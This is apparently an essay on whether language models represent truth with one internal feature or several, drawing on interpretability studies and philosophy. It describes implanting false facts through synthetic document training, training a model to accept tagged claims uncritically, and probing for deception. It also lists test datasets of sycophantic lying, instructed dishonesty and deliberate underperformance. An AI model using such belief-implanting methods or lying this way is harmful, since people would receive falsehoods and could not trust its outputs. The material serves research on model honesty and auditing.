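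Storing a fact once also doesn't give a network a feature that marks statements as true. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that the company's model Claude uses unconnected mechanisms for the fact that bananas are yellow and for confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If that is typical, compression could explain why a network has one copy of each fact without determining how many truth features it has.

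Description length can also be applied directly to the number of features. Two truth features take more bits to describe than one, but the network pays this cost only once, while better predictions save bits on every example. Marty and colleagues therefore expect a network to switch to a more complex solution when there is enough data:

number of examples at the switch = extra bits to describe the model / bits saved per example

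Suppose separate truth features for medicine and geography take 10,000 more bits to describe than a shared one, but save 0.001 bits per statement because reliability differs between the two domains. The savings would equal the extra description length after ten million statements, which is few compared with the text used to train a large language model. A preference for simplicity would then lead to a shared feature only if separating the domains barely improved predictions. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

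Marty and colleagues tested their account on images of handwritten digits. A network had to classify each digit as below or above five, and could use its shape, colour or a small watermark. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue. The watermarks were more complicated, but they revealed which group of images a digit came from, which mattered because the links between clues and answers differed between groups. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched clues in the order that description length predicts. With enough data, a network should start using the watermarks even though they stop working on new groups of images. For a language model, the equivalent would be learning who is reliable about what, instead of relying on one general truth feature. But the experiments used labelled images, so they don't show that the same trade-off determines how a language model represents truth.

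## Implanted false facts and the argument from coherence

If different writers are reliable about different subjects, a network can predict text slightly better with a separate truth feature for each subject. But people also write texts that reason across subjects, and to predict these a network has to combine what it represents as true in one subject with what it represents as true in another. This is a reason to expect a single truth feature, or at least a common scale for credences.

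### An inference from chemistry and law

Suppose a text describes a tin of paint, and the next sentence depends on whether a shop may sell it. A network could work this out from two premises:

- Chemistry: the paint contains more than a certain amount of lead.
- Law: paint with more lead than that is illegal to sell.

Suppose the network's credence is 0.9 in the chemical premise and 0.8 in the legal one. The chance that at least one of them is false is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so its credence that both are true should be at least 0.7. It shouldn't exceed 0.8 either, because two premises can't be more probable together than the weaker one is alone. For credences p and q, the rule is

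max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both true) ≤ min(p, q)

If both premises are true, selling the paint is illegal, so the credence in that conclusion should also be at least 0.7. It can be higher than 0.8, since the law might ban the paint for some other reason.

These bounds are only useful if both numbers are on the same scale. Suppose the network's legal feature is overconfident, and only 80% of the statements it assigns 0.95 are true. If the network used 0.95 without correction, it would place the credence that both premises are true between 0.85 and 0.9, instead of between 0.7 and 0.8. To avoid this error, it has to convert the legal value before combining it with the chemical one.

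Converting values directly between the scales of ten domains takes 10 × 9 = 90 one-way conversions. If the network instead converts every value to a common scale and back, it needs only 20.

| Domains | Direct conversions | Conversions through a common scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 |

A value on the common scale would be an elementary truth feature, because the network would compute it for every topic. But the domain-specific features would still be its inputs, so this arrangement fits the mixed view better than a strict single-feature view.

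The saving also depends on how many pairs of domains texts combine. Ten domains form 45 pairs, but if texts combined only nine of them, 18 direct conversions would be enough, two for each pair. A network may not need conversions at all. If training makes every domain's feature well calibrated, so that statements with a value of 0.8 are true 80% of the time, the values are already comparable even though the features are separate. The argument therefore supports a common scale more strongly than a common feature.

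### Is the most consistent feature the model's own belief?

Coherence might also help an auditor choose between truth-like features. A reader of Burns's proposal suggested checking which feature is most consistent under implication. If a feature marks both "P" and "if P, then Q" as true, it should also mark "Q" as true. This is a stronger requirement than the negation test. The reader also suggested extending it to other rules of logic and to probabilities.

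For probabilities, the rule follows from the bound above:

P(Q) ≥ P(P) + P(if P, then Q) − 1

Suppose two features both assign a credence of 0.9 to "the paint contains too much lead" and 0.9 to "if it does, selling it is illegal". Each should then assign at least 0.8 to "selling it is illegal". If one assigns 0.85 and the other 0.5, only the second falls short, by 0.3. An auditor could average these shortfalls over many inferences and choose the feature with the lowest average.

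The reader expected this to favour the model's own beliefs for two reasons. First, a superhuman model should be more consistent than people, so its beliefs should be more consistent than its feature for human opinion. Second, keeping a set of beliefs consistent takes computation, and a model should spend less of it on imaginary worlds or another AI's beliefs than on its own. Similarly, people find it much easier to tell the truth consistently than to describe an equally complicated false world.

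This proposal only requires rival features to be less coherent than the model's own beliefs, while the earlier proposals based on logical rules required every rival to be incoherent. It helps with careless pretences, but not with the coherent false systems that a network can learn from its training text.

The comparison can also mislead when a feature's probabilities are close to 0.5. A feature that assigns every statement a probability of 0.5 never violates the rule, because the lower bound is then zero. Burns expected a feature for human opinion to be near 0.5 on questions that only the model can answer, so it would look perfectly consistent on those questions. An auditor would have to compare features whose probabilities are about equally far from 0.5.

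A network also may not use most of its computation on its own beliefs. Training rewards whatever improves predictions, and a popular fictional world or a long-established religious doctrine may come up in far more text than an obscure scientific question.

### Beliefs in fragments

Some philosophers deny that even a person has a single coherent set of beliefs. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each consistent by itself, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. He didn't notice the contradiction because he never used all three at once.

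Robert Stalnaker similarly allows one person to have several belief states, each of which guides action in its own context. On this account, drawing a conclusion from things one already believes can take work, because the premises may be in different states. Andy Egan argues that fragmentation can be useful, because if one way of forming beliefs is unreliable, keeping its results apart from the rest limits how far its errors spread.

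Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo add that a person may have access to information for one task and not for another. Someone may be unable to name an English word that ends in "mt", yet immediately recognise that "dreamt" is one. A network with fragmented beliefs could likewise give different values to the same statement depending on the task it is prompted to do. Its fragments could therefore be divided by task rather than by subject, and needn't match the domains of the separate-features view.

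### The cost of full coherence

Full coherence requires a lot of computation because each extra statement doubles the number of possible combinations of true and false, as in the counting objection to Burns's proposal. Some methods avoid checking every combination in many cases, but no known method is fast for every set of statements. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can't check each new statement against everything else it has learned.

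Training doesn't require a network's beliefs to be coherent. Conflicting beliefs increase the loss only when a text brings them together and the conflict makes the network's prediction worse. Suppose one text in a million combines the chemistry of paint with consumer law, and handling the inference correctly reduces the loss on that text by two bits. The average reduction is then two millionths of a bit per text. Texts that combine medicine and law are presumably much more common, because of malpractice cases and drug regulation, so training should do more to make beliefs about those two subjects consistent.

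Fragmentation therefore predicts that a network will violate the probability bounds more often for combinations of statements that people rarely use together. If a network converts all its credences to a common scale, violations shouldn't be more common across domains than within them when the inferences are equally difficult.

### Training a model on a false world

If a model's beliefs are coherent, giving it a new belief should change its answers to other questions too. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by implanting 24 false facts, usually in Llama-3.3-70B and one at a time. They chose facts of four kinds:

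| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

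For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another language model turned this description into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers trained the model on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this with two other methods. One put the false fact in the model's prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. The other, AlphaEdit, directly changed the weights that link a subject to an attribute.

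To see how widely each implanted fact affected a model's answers, Slocum and colleagues asked questions that depended on the fact without mentioning it. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out answers too ambiguous to classify.

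Document training and prompting both spread the facts to related questions, although the effect was weaker for egregious facts in practical tasks such as writing code. Editing the weights directly with AlphaEdit usually altered one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent set of beliefs. This may be because a network stores a fact in many places, so that changing one of them isn't enough. It may also be because of the method, since AlphaEdit is designed for short associations and Slocum and colleagues had trouble breaking their longer stories into suitable pieces.

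Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed the number of different instructions used to write them, down to a single set of paraphrases. Variety made little difference to direct questions about the fact, but varied documents worked much better on questions that required the model to apply the fact elsewhere. A network that automatically worked out the consequences of each new belief would have depended less on varied training text. The result fits the prediction that training produces coherence mainly where texts connect the subjects, though the varied documents may also have spelled out some of the consequences.

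Some of the spread may come from the implanted fact being prominent in the model rather than from inference. Training on the synthetic documents alone made models bring up the implanted subject when answering distantly related questions. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and a special label to the start of each synthetic document greatly reduced this, but the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training.

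### Beliefs that survive in one context and not another

Prompted models also applied false facts several steps away from the original claim. But when Slocum and colleagues told models to question what they had been taught, or had another model argue against the false fact for four turns, the prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the document-trained models mostly kept their beliefs. A model can therefore work out the consequences of a false assumption without believing it, at least well enough for a judge that compares whole answers. This is a problem for the idea that pretences can be detected because they are less coherent. The judge didn't measure the probabilities of linked statements, though, and a test that did might still find a difference.

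Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true, and it did well on several tests of belief. The pretence was easier to detect in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm. In those, the model used the false fact much less often than a document-trained model did, both for subtle facts and for events before the end of the training data.

A model can also keep a pretence separate from its beliefs during training. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the prompt told it to pretend that a false fact was true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer used the false fact. They suggest that the training had changed the part of the model that handles role-play instead of the part it uses for ordinary answers. By contrast, starting each synthetic document with a warning that its contents were false weakened belief only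 in the egregious facts.

Egregious falsehoods were the hardest to implant firmly. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a passage that relied on it. This closely resembles Lewis's account of fragmented belief, since the model used one law to calculate and a different one to criticize. Planets wouldn't have stable orbits under an inverse cube law, so a coherent believer would have to give up most of astronomy.

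Egregious false facts may be harder to implant because they conflict with much more of what a model has learned, which would be a sign of coherence. A simpler explanation is that the correct facts appear in far more training text. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false answer before being trained on it predicted much of the variation in how well implanting worked, with r² values near 0.6 on most measures. But that probability would reflect both how often the model had seen the correct fact and how much else contradicted the false one, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

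Models also did little to resolve contradictions when Slocum and colleagues pointed out known facts that conflicted with an implanted one. Document-trained models often offered a vague way to reconcile the two. The researchers also implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and told it to look for contradictions while reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens. The extra reasoning had a negligible effect, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question deeply held beliefs.

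### Truth probes on implanted facts

To test how the models represented these facts, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted facts. They counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false. Except for the most egregious facts, the probe usually met this standard, whether the facts were implanted by document training or by prompting. A truth direction learned from general knowledge therefore also applied to implanted facts about golf and concrete, as the single-feature view predicts.

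But the probe gave similar readings for facts supplied in the prompt, which models readily abandoned. It may have detected what is true in the current context instead of what the model would keep asserting when challenged. Such a shared direction could work across domains and still be the wrong feature for an auditor to use.

In a stricter test on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of these 60 topics, they trained a probe to separate true from false on the other 59, then tested it on the one left out. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but misclassified all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

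So one linear direction could still separate most implanted falsehoods from true statements on topics outside the probe's training data, but it may not represent disbelief. When Slocum and colleagues examined one of these probes, it responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents used unusually many words expressing surprise, which could have made the false facts detectable. Including true implanted facts in the training data helped control for signs of synthetic text, but perhaps not for signs that a claim was surprising.

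Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured something closer to rejection. They translated Qwen3-8B's internal activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms were prominent when the original model had a false fact in its prompt. A model trained on documents about one false fact did not show this reaction to that fact but still showed it to other false facts, so the training had not disabled its general ability to recognise falsehoods.

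The same kind of training, on a single false fact, did make models worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models whether each of 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts and an invented substance called orrenite, was real. The decline is surprising if one truth feature handles both tasks, because the models still recognised false statements. But Sutradhar and Roger measured recognition of false statements from internal activations and recognition of fictional things from the models' answers, so the measurements may not be comparable. Training on documents full of invented people and institutions could also have taught the models to answer "real" more often.

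They also trained one model to accept whatever claim appears in a special tag in its prompt. The share of answers that used an unfamiliar false claim without citing the tag rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The internal words for falsity largely disappeared for tagged claims. A model can apparently learn a general way to accept claims, which would be easier if different subjects shared some mechanisms for belief. But the new claims came from the same generator as the training facts, so the training had probably covered similar subjects.

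### Spread without a truth feature

A network can apply an implanted fact in many contexts without using a truth feature. If training replaces 350°F with 450°F wherever the network stores the baking temperature, the network will use the new number both for oven code and for bakery safety. It doesn't have to represent whether "cakes bake at 450°F" is true. This explanation is more plausible given Anthropic's finding that Claude uses unconnected mechanisms for the colour of bananas and for the truth of a statement about that colour.

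Many of the related questions also stay within one field. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A separate feature for physics and astronomy could account for that change.

Other questions crossed fields, but the transcripts show that a false claim's effect on the answers is hard to measure. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that financial traders unconsciously follow the Fibonacci sequence, then asked about tuition revenue from graduate programmes in psychology and finance. It estimated $66 million. A model edited with AlphaEdit estimated $23.4 million without using the claim, and a prompted model estimated $23 million even though its answer mentioned the claim. The first model's higher estimate may therefore have had little to do with the claim.

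A better test of a common scale would implant two facts from different fields. One set of documents could teach a model that an invented dye contains a compound, and another set could teach it that the compound is illegal, with no document mentioning both facts. Varying the number of documents in each set should give the model different credences, p and q, in the two facts. Researchers could then ask the model whether the dye is illegal and check whether its credence is at least p + q − 1. If the credence fell below that bound more often than in equally difficult inferences from two chemical premises, that would count against a common scale. If it didn't, the model could still have separate features that all happen to be calibrated. Slocum and colleagues tested the spread of one implanted fact at a time, so their models never had to combine two new beliefs.

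## Whether truth is a natural abstraction

The argument from coherence depends on how often texts combine different subjects, while another argument for a shared truth feature depends on the world those texts describe. Some ways of summarising the world may be so useful that almost any capable learner will find them. If truth is one of them, a network should represent it for the same reason that it represents temperature or trees.

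John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls the general idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to *Natural Abstractions*, a review of his work by other researchers, the hypothesis starts from the claim that small high-level summaries can stand in for complicated low-level systems. To predict how a container of gas affects its surroundings, for example, you need its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are also the concepts people ordinarily use, and many kinds of learner will end up with roughly the same ones.

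### The two conditions for a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing the variable directly. Suppose the observations have parts X₁, …, Xₙ. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
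- Redundancy: the parts repeat the information about Λ, so you can still work it out when some of them are missing.

In the weaker version of redundancy, you can recover Λ after leaving out any one part. Wentworth and Lorell now use a stronger version, in which any single part is enough to recover Λ. They write this as H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε, where H is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once you know the part Xᵢ, and ε is a small number. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* marks the change from the earlier condition.

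A standard example is a coin of unknown bias, flipped 2,000 times. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so mediation holds. Leaving out one flip changes the share of heads by at most 0.0005, so the weaker redundancy condition approximately holds too. The stronger condition fails if each flip is a separate part, because one flip gives very little information about the bias. But if the parts are two batches of 1,000 flips, either batch gives the bias to within about 0.03, and the bias approximately meets both conditions.

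Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that makes the parts independent must contain all the information that every part reveals by itself. The two batches of coin flips are linked only through the bias, so if both show that heads are more common than tails, the bias must contain that information. They assume that every bias is equally likely beforehand and calculate that seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

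The theorem matters for learners with different concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a latent that fully explains how the parts are connected. If Alice's latent is natural, any such latent Bob has will determine it. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob could use either part as his latent, and Alice's latent would then have to be recoverable from that part alone.

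This doesn't prove that learners will use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, which suits a predictor with limited capacity. It also contains all the information that every part reveals on its own, which suits a learner that can't rely on any one input.

Even if truth were a natural latent, the theorem would imply little about how a network stores it. Bob's latents determine Alice's, but calculating Alice's from Bob's could be extremely complicated. A linear probe might not be able to do it, and the latent might not be an elementary feature of Bob's model.

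### Reliability meets the conditions, but truth doesn't

The following analysis applies Wentworth and Lorell's conditions to truth, which they don't do themselves. Suppose a document's author is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 95% of a careful author's statements are true, compared with 60% of a careless author's. The document contains 40 statements, and the parts are the truth values of the first 20 and the last 20. Once you know which kind of author wrote it, knowing whether one statement is true doesn't help you predict whether another is, so mediation holds.

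Redundancy approximately holds as well. A careful author typically gets 19 of 20 statements right, and the ratio between the chances of this result for a careful and a careless author is

(0.95/0.6)¹⁹ × (0.05/0.4) ≈ 774

Half of a text by a careless author typically has 12 true statements and 8 false ones, and a careless author is about 68,000 times as likely as a careful one to produce such a half. Either half is therefore usually enough to identify the kind of author. This makes reliability, the hidden variable in the artificial texts of Ravfogel and colleagues, an approximate natural latent.

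Differences between subjects complicate this. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents The Math*, an earlier account of the theory, a reader imagined three boxes of donuts, two with the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate and one with a different ratio. Similarly, suppose the first two parts of a document are about medicine and the third is about geography, and the author's reliability in one subject is unrelated to reliability in the other. A latent that makes the medical parts independent has to include the author's reliability in medicine, which can't be inferred from the geography part. So no latent meets both conditions for all three parts, although reliability in medicine is a natural latent for the first two.

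Suppose three unrelated statements, "copper conducts electricity", "7 is a prime number" and "Nairobi is in Kenya", each appear in a true or a false version, independently of the others. A latent that can be recovered without the copper statement must be determined by the other two truth values, so changing the truth of the copper statement alone can't change the latent. The same applies to the other two statements, so the latent never changes and contains no information. A list of all three truth values doesn't meet the condition either, because the entry for a statement can't be recovered when that statement is left out.

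Related statements have correlated truth values. If "ash fell on the town" is true, "the airport closed" is more likely to be true. A volcanic eruption links the two, so the natural latent is whether the volcano erupted. In general, the latent behind such a correlation is some fact about the author or the world, and this fact differs from case to case. All true statements do share a relation to the world, namely that the world is as the statement describes it.

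Another reader in the same discussion thought that a good method for finding abstractions should find "tree" in a thousand examples of trees, but nothing in a mixture of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. By the two conditions, true statements about all subjects, taken together, are more like the mixture than the thousand trees.

### One circuit for many comparisons

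The best reply to this analysis is that a network can benefit from computing a relation with one circuit even if the cases it covers have no common cause. For example, the subjects of two unrelated sentences are singular or plural independently of each other, but a network has to make the verb agree with the subject in both. One circuit for agreement needs far fewer weights than a separate circuit for every noun.

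Truth could work the same way. Suppose comparing a statement with information stored in the network takes 1,000 weights, and the network does this in 50 domains. Separate circuits would take 50,000 weights. A shared circuit would take 1,000, plus the weights that convert each domain's answers into a common format. If the conversion takes 200 weights per domain, the total is 11,000. If it takes more than 980 per domain, separate circuits use fewer weights.

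These numbers are invented, but they show that the reply depends on how similar the answers from different domains already are. A recalled capital and a computed sum are both specific answers that a network could compare with the answer in the text. It's less clear what a network would compare with "cruelty is wrong". Where domains can share a circuit, the result should be an elementary truth feature. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so a shared circuit would write its output along the same direction whatever the topic.

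The relation might itself be a natural latent. A learner that doesn't know what "true" means could learn it from examples, each with a statement, the relevant facts and a verdict. The rule behind the verdicts plays the same role as the coin's bias. Given the rule, the examples are independent, and you can still recover the rule if any one example is removed. Ordinary text contains many such verdicts, in corrections, exam answers and arguments. But people give verdicts according to what they accept, so these examples fit a rule for human acceptance at least as well as a rule for truth.

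According to a reply in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Intro*, natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to another. Two people's concepts of snow, for example, couldn't be almost but not quite the same. If this held for truth, an auditor who found a feature very close to truth could be confident that it was truth itself. But "true" and "accepted by scientists" are both useful for predicting text, and they agree on nearly every statement an auditor can check.

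The same discussion gives a reason to expect a feature for whether people accept a claim as true. An otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict what happens elsewhere. Acceptance affects what people write in laws, textbooks and arguments, whether or not the claim is true.

### Convergence between networks

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed a similar idea about neural networks, the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), the hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data, for different tasks, may converge towards a common statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of people in a cave who see only the shadows of objects and take them for the whole of reality.

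The original evidence came from Huh and colleagues. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) recounts their finding that more capable language models align more closely with larger vision models, although the two kinds of model learn from separate data.

A common way to measure this uses pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers find its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model's activations. They do the same for its caption in the language model, and count how many items appear on both lists. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses 1,024 pictures and captions to compare 12 language models with 17 vision models. With this many items, two unrelated models would share, on average, about 0.1 neighbours out of ten by chance. But if researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, chance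 produces higher scores for deeper models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this effect and for a similar effect of layer width. After these corrections, most of the earlier evidence that the overall geometry converges disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained significant. The paper calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and presents it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

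Other re-tests in 2026 also found partial convergence. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer language models still follow the trend, provided the captions are clean and informative. But separately trained vision and language models remain much less similar to each other than models of the same kind are. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) find that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They trace this to the data, so they don't expect larger models to fix it. By contrast, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) claims that vision and language models agree approximately up to a rotation, which is a linear map, though it compares them in a different space.

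The Platonic hypothesis is about similarity between networks, so even full convergence wouldn't imply that a single network uses the same truth feature across domains. Two networks could represent Paris, copper and prime numbers identically and still each have separate truth features for geography, chemistry and arithmetic. A vision model also has no obvious use for a feature that marks statements as true, because images don't assert anything.

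The usual tests would probably miss a truth feature. Suppose captions on different subjects are 10 units apart in a language model, and making a caption false moves it 1 unit at right angles to those differences. A true caption on one subject and a false caption on another are then √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, units apart, so the lists of nearest neighbours would hardly change. Few of the captions in these tests should be false, also, because they are meant to describe their pictures.

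Convergence gives some support to the argument for one reusable circuit. If capable networks represent the world in a common format, statements on different subjects should be easier to check against that representation. But *An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality* argues that current models converge on a statistical picture of the world as human instruments and theories present it. A network that checks statements against this picture would repeat its errors. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* likens shared abstractions to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. If that comparison is right, a truth feature could be common among today's language models but absent from models trained differently.

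### Truth without an underlying nature

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether true statements have anything substantial in common. Deflationists think they don't. Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, contrasts "true" with "magnetic". Physics can explain what magnetism is, so it's tempting to expect a similar discovery about truth. Horwich thinks this is a mistake caused by the similar grammar of the two words. In his view, our theory of truth needs nothing beyond statements of this form:

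The proposition that p is true if and only if p.

The proposition that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white. There is one such statement for each proposition, and Horwich argues that nothing deeper explains them all.

On this account, people need the word "true" because they sometimes want to endorse a claim without being able to state it. Suppose Oscar is a good judge of food, but you didn't catch his last remark. You can still believe that what he said is true. If you later learn that he said eels are good, you can conclude that eels are good.

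Horwich responds to the objection that truth must have a nature because it helps to explain things, such as why careful observation usually leads to true beliefs. He argues that the individual cases already explain this. People learn to say "that's red" in good light when something red is there, so such reports are usually right. "That's green" and other kinds of report have their own explanations, some of which overlap, and no general property of truth is needed.

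Applied to a network, this reply fits the separate-features view, or the mixed view where the explanations overlap. One mechanism would make the network right about colours, another about capitals and another about sums. Once these mechanisms were accounted for, a truth feature would have no further property to detect.

But Horwich's account of the word "true" gives a reason to expect a general representation. To predict a reliable author's next statement, a network needs the equivalent of "whatever this author says is true" before the statement appears. It then has to derive particular claims from that, as you did with Oscar and the eels. A network could therefore have one feature for endorsing claims, even if those claims share no underlying property.

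### Different properties in the same role

Pluralists hold that there is more than one way of being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) suggests that statements in fields such as mathematics, morals and chemistry may be true in different ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth*, Crispin Wright revived the idea in his 1992 book *Truth and Objectivity*, and Michael Lynch has since developed it.

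*Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth* (Misak, 2026) quotes a version of pluralism about truth from Pedersen and Cory Wright. In this version, a statement about ordinary objects might be true because it corresponds to reality, a statement of arithmetic because it coheres with the axioms, and the claim that some consumer product is good because most people endorse it.

These properties need something in common, or there would be no reason to call them all truth. According to Lynch, they play the same role. *Truth in English and elsewhere* describes such a role. A belief has the property if and only if things are as the belief represents them. Other things being equal, it's correct to hold beliefs that have the property, and such beliefs are a worthy goal of inquiry. If exactly one property fits this description, there is one kind of truth, but several might fit.

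In Lynch's theory, different properties play the role of truth in different domains. *Functional Pluralism* (2005) presents an earlier version, in which truth is a single higher-order property that depends on these properties without reducing to them. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his 2009 book *Truth as One and Many* offers only two candidates for the role, a kind of correspondence and a kind of coherence.

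A network would fit the mixed view if, for example, it checked statements about objects against its model of the world and mathematical statements against axioms, then passed both results to one general feature that it used to answer questions and draw conclusions.

Pluralism also predicts which subjects should have separate truth features. Geography and medicine both describe things that don't depend on what people think, so their statements should be true in the same way and share a feature, separate from any feature for mathematics or ethics. If separate features instead develop because different writers are reliable about different subjects, geography and medicine could have different features too.

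### From theories of truth to features in a network

These predictions are uncertain because neither theory is about how a mind or a network detects truth. A learner can have several ways of detecting one property, or one concept that covers several properties. For example, people used one concept of jade long before chemists found that it covers two different minerals. A network could likewise have one truth feature even if pluralists are right, because training rewards better predictions of text regardless of what makes the statements true.

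Horwich's schema makes "bananas are yellow" equivalent to "it's true that bananas are yellow", but Anthropic's finding about Claude suggests that a network can process the two claims with unconnected mechanisms.

Deflationism also supports the separate-features view less than it first appears to, because the single-feature view is about belief. Horwich can deny that true statements share an underlying property and still accept that beliefs share one, so deflationism leaves open whether belief has a common mechanism. Someone who believes that copper conducts electricity and that 7 is prime has the same attitude to both statements, is willing to assert both, and uses both in reasoning. A network could have one feature for this attitude while relying on entirely different evidence in each domain.

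Pluralism predicts a division between ethics and geography, which researchers can test by including ethical statements in their probing data. But finding that division wouldn't confirm pluralism. People disagree much more about ethics than about the location of cities, so a network that only tracks what different writers believe could show the same division.

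## The truth spectrum experiments and what a joint probe finds

If a network has one truth feature, a probe trained on one kind of statement should also work on other kinds. Researchers can test this without comparing subjects as different as ethics and geography. The smallest difference they can test is negation, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

### Negation and a second truth direction

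Early probes failed on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on statements without negations, using Meta's LLaMA-30B. The probes correctly classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts, a subject left out of training, but only 37–41% of the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to just 53–60%.

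Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two truth directions instead of one. They approximated the activation of a statement s as

a(s) = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but it is reversed for negated ones, where the false statements lie further along it.

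Affirmative statements alone don't separate the two directions, so a probe trained on them has weights of roughly w = t_G + t_P. In negated statements, truth changes the activation along t_G − t_P, and the probe's score changes in proportion to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

where |t| is the length of a direction. If t_P is longer, the probe sorts negated statements backwards. If the lengths are equal, it can't sort them at all.

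The relative strength of the two directions depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the polarity-sensitive direction explains about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%, which fits the backwards scores in early layers. At layer 12 each explains about 33%, and after that the general direction dominates. Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12 of a closely related model, so the two directions they found may be equally strong only temporarily, partway through the network's computation.

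Training on affirmative and negated statements together mostly solves the problem. When Bürger and colleagues left one topic at a time out of the training data, probes trained this way correctly classified about 94% of the statements on that topic.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues compared a much wider range of statements, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. Five of their datasets contain true and false statements of different types:

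| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", about telling a jury the correct information |

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. In the comparison cases, the user favoured the answer the model had already given. For expectation-inverted lying, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as a lie. Three older deception tests, on insider trading, role-play and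 deliberate underperformance, brought the total to ten domains.

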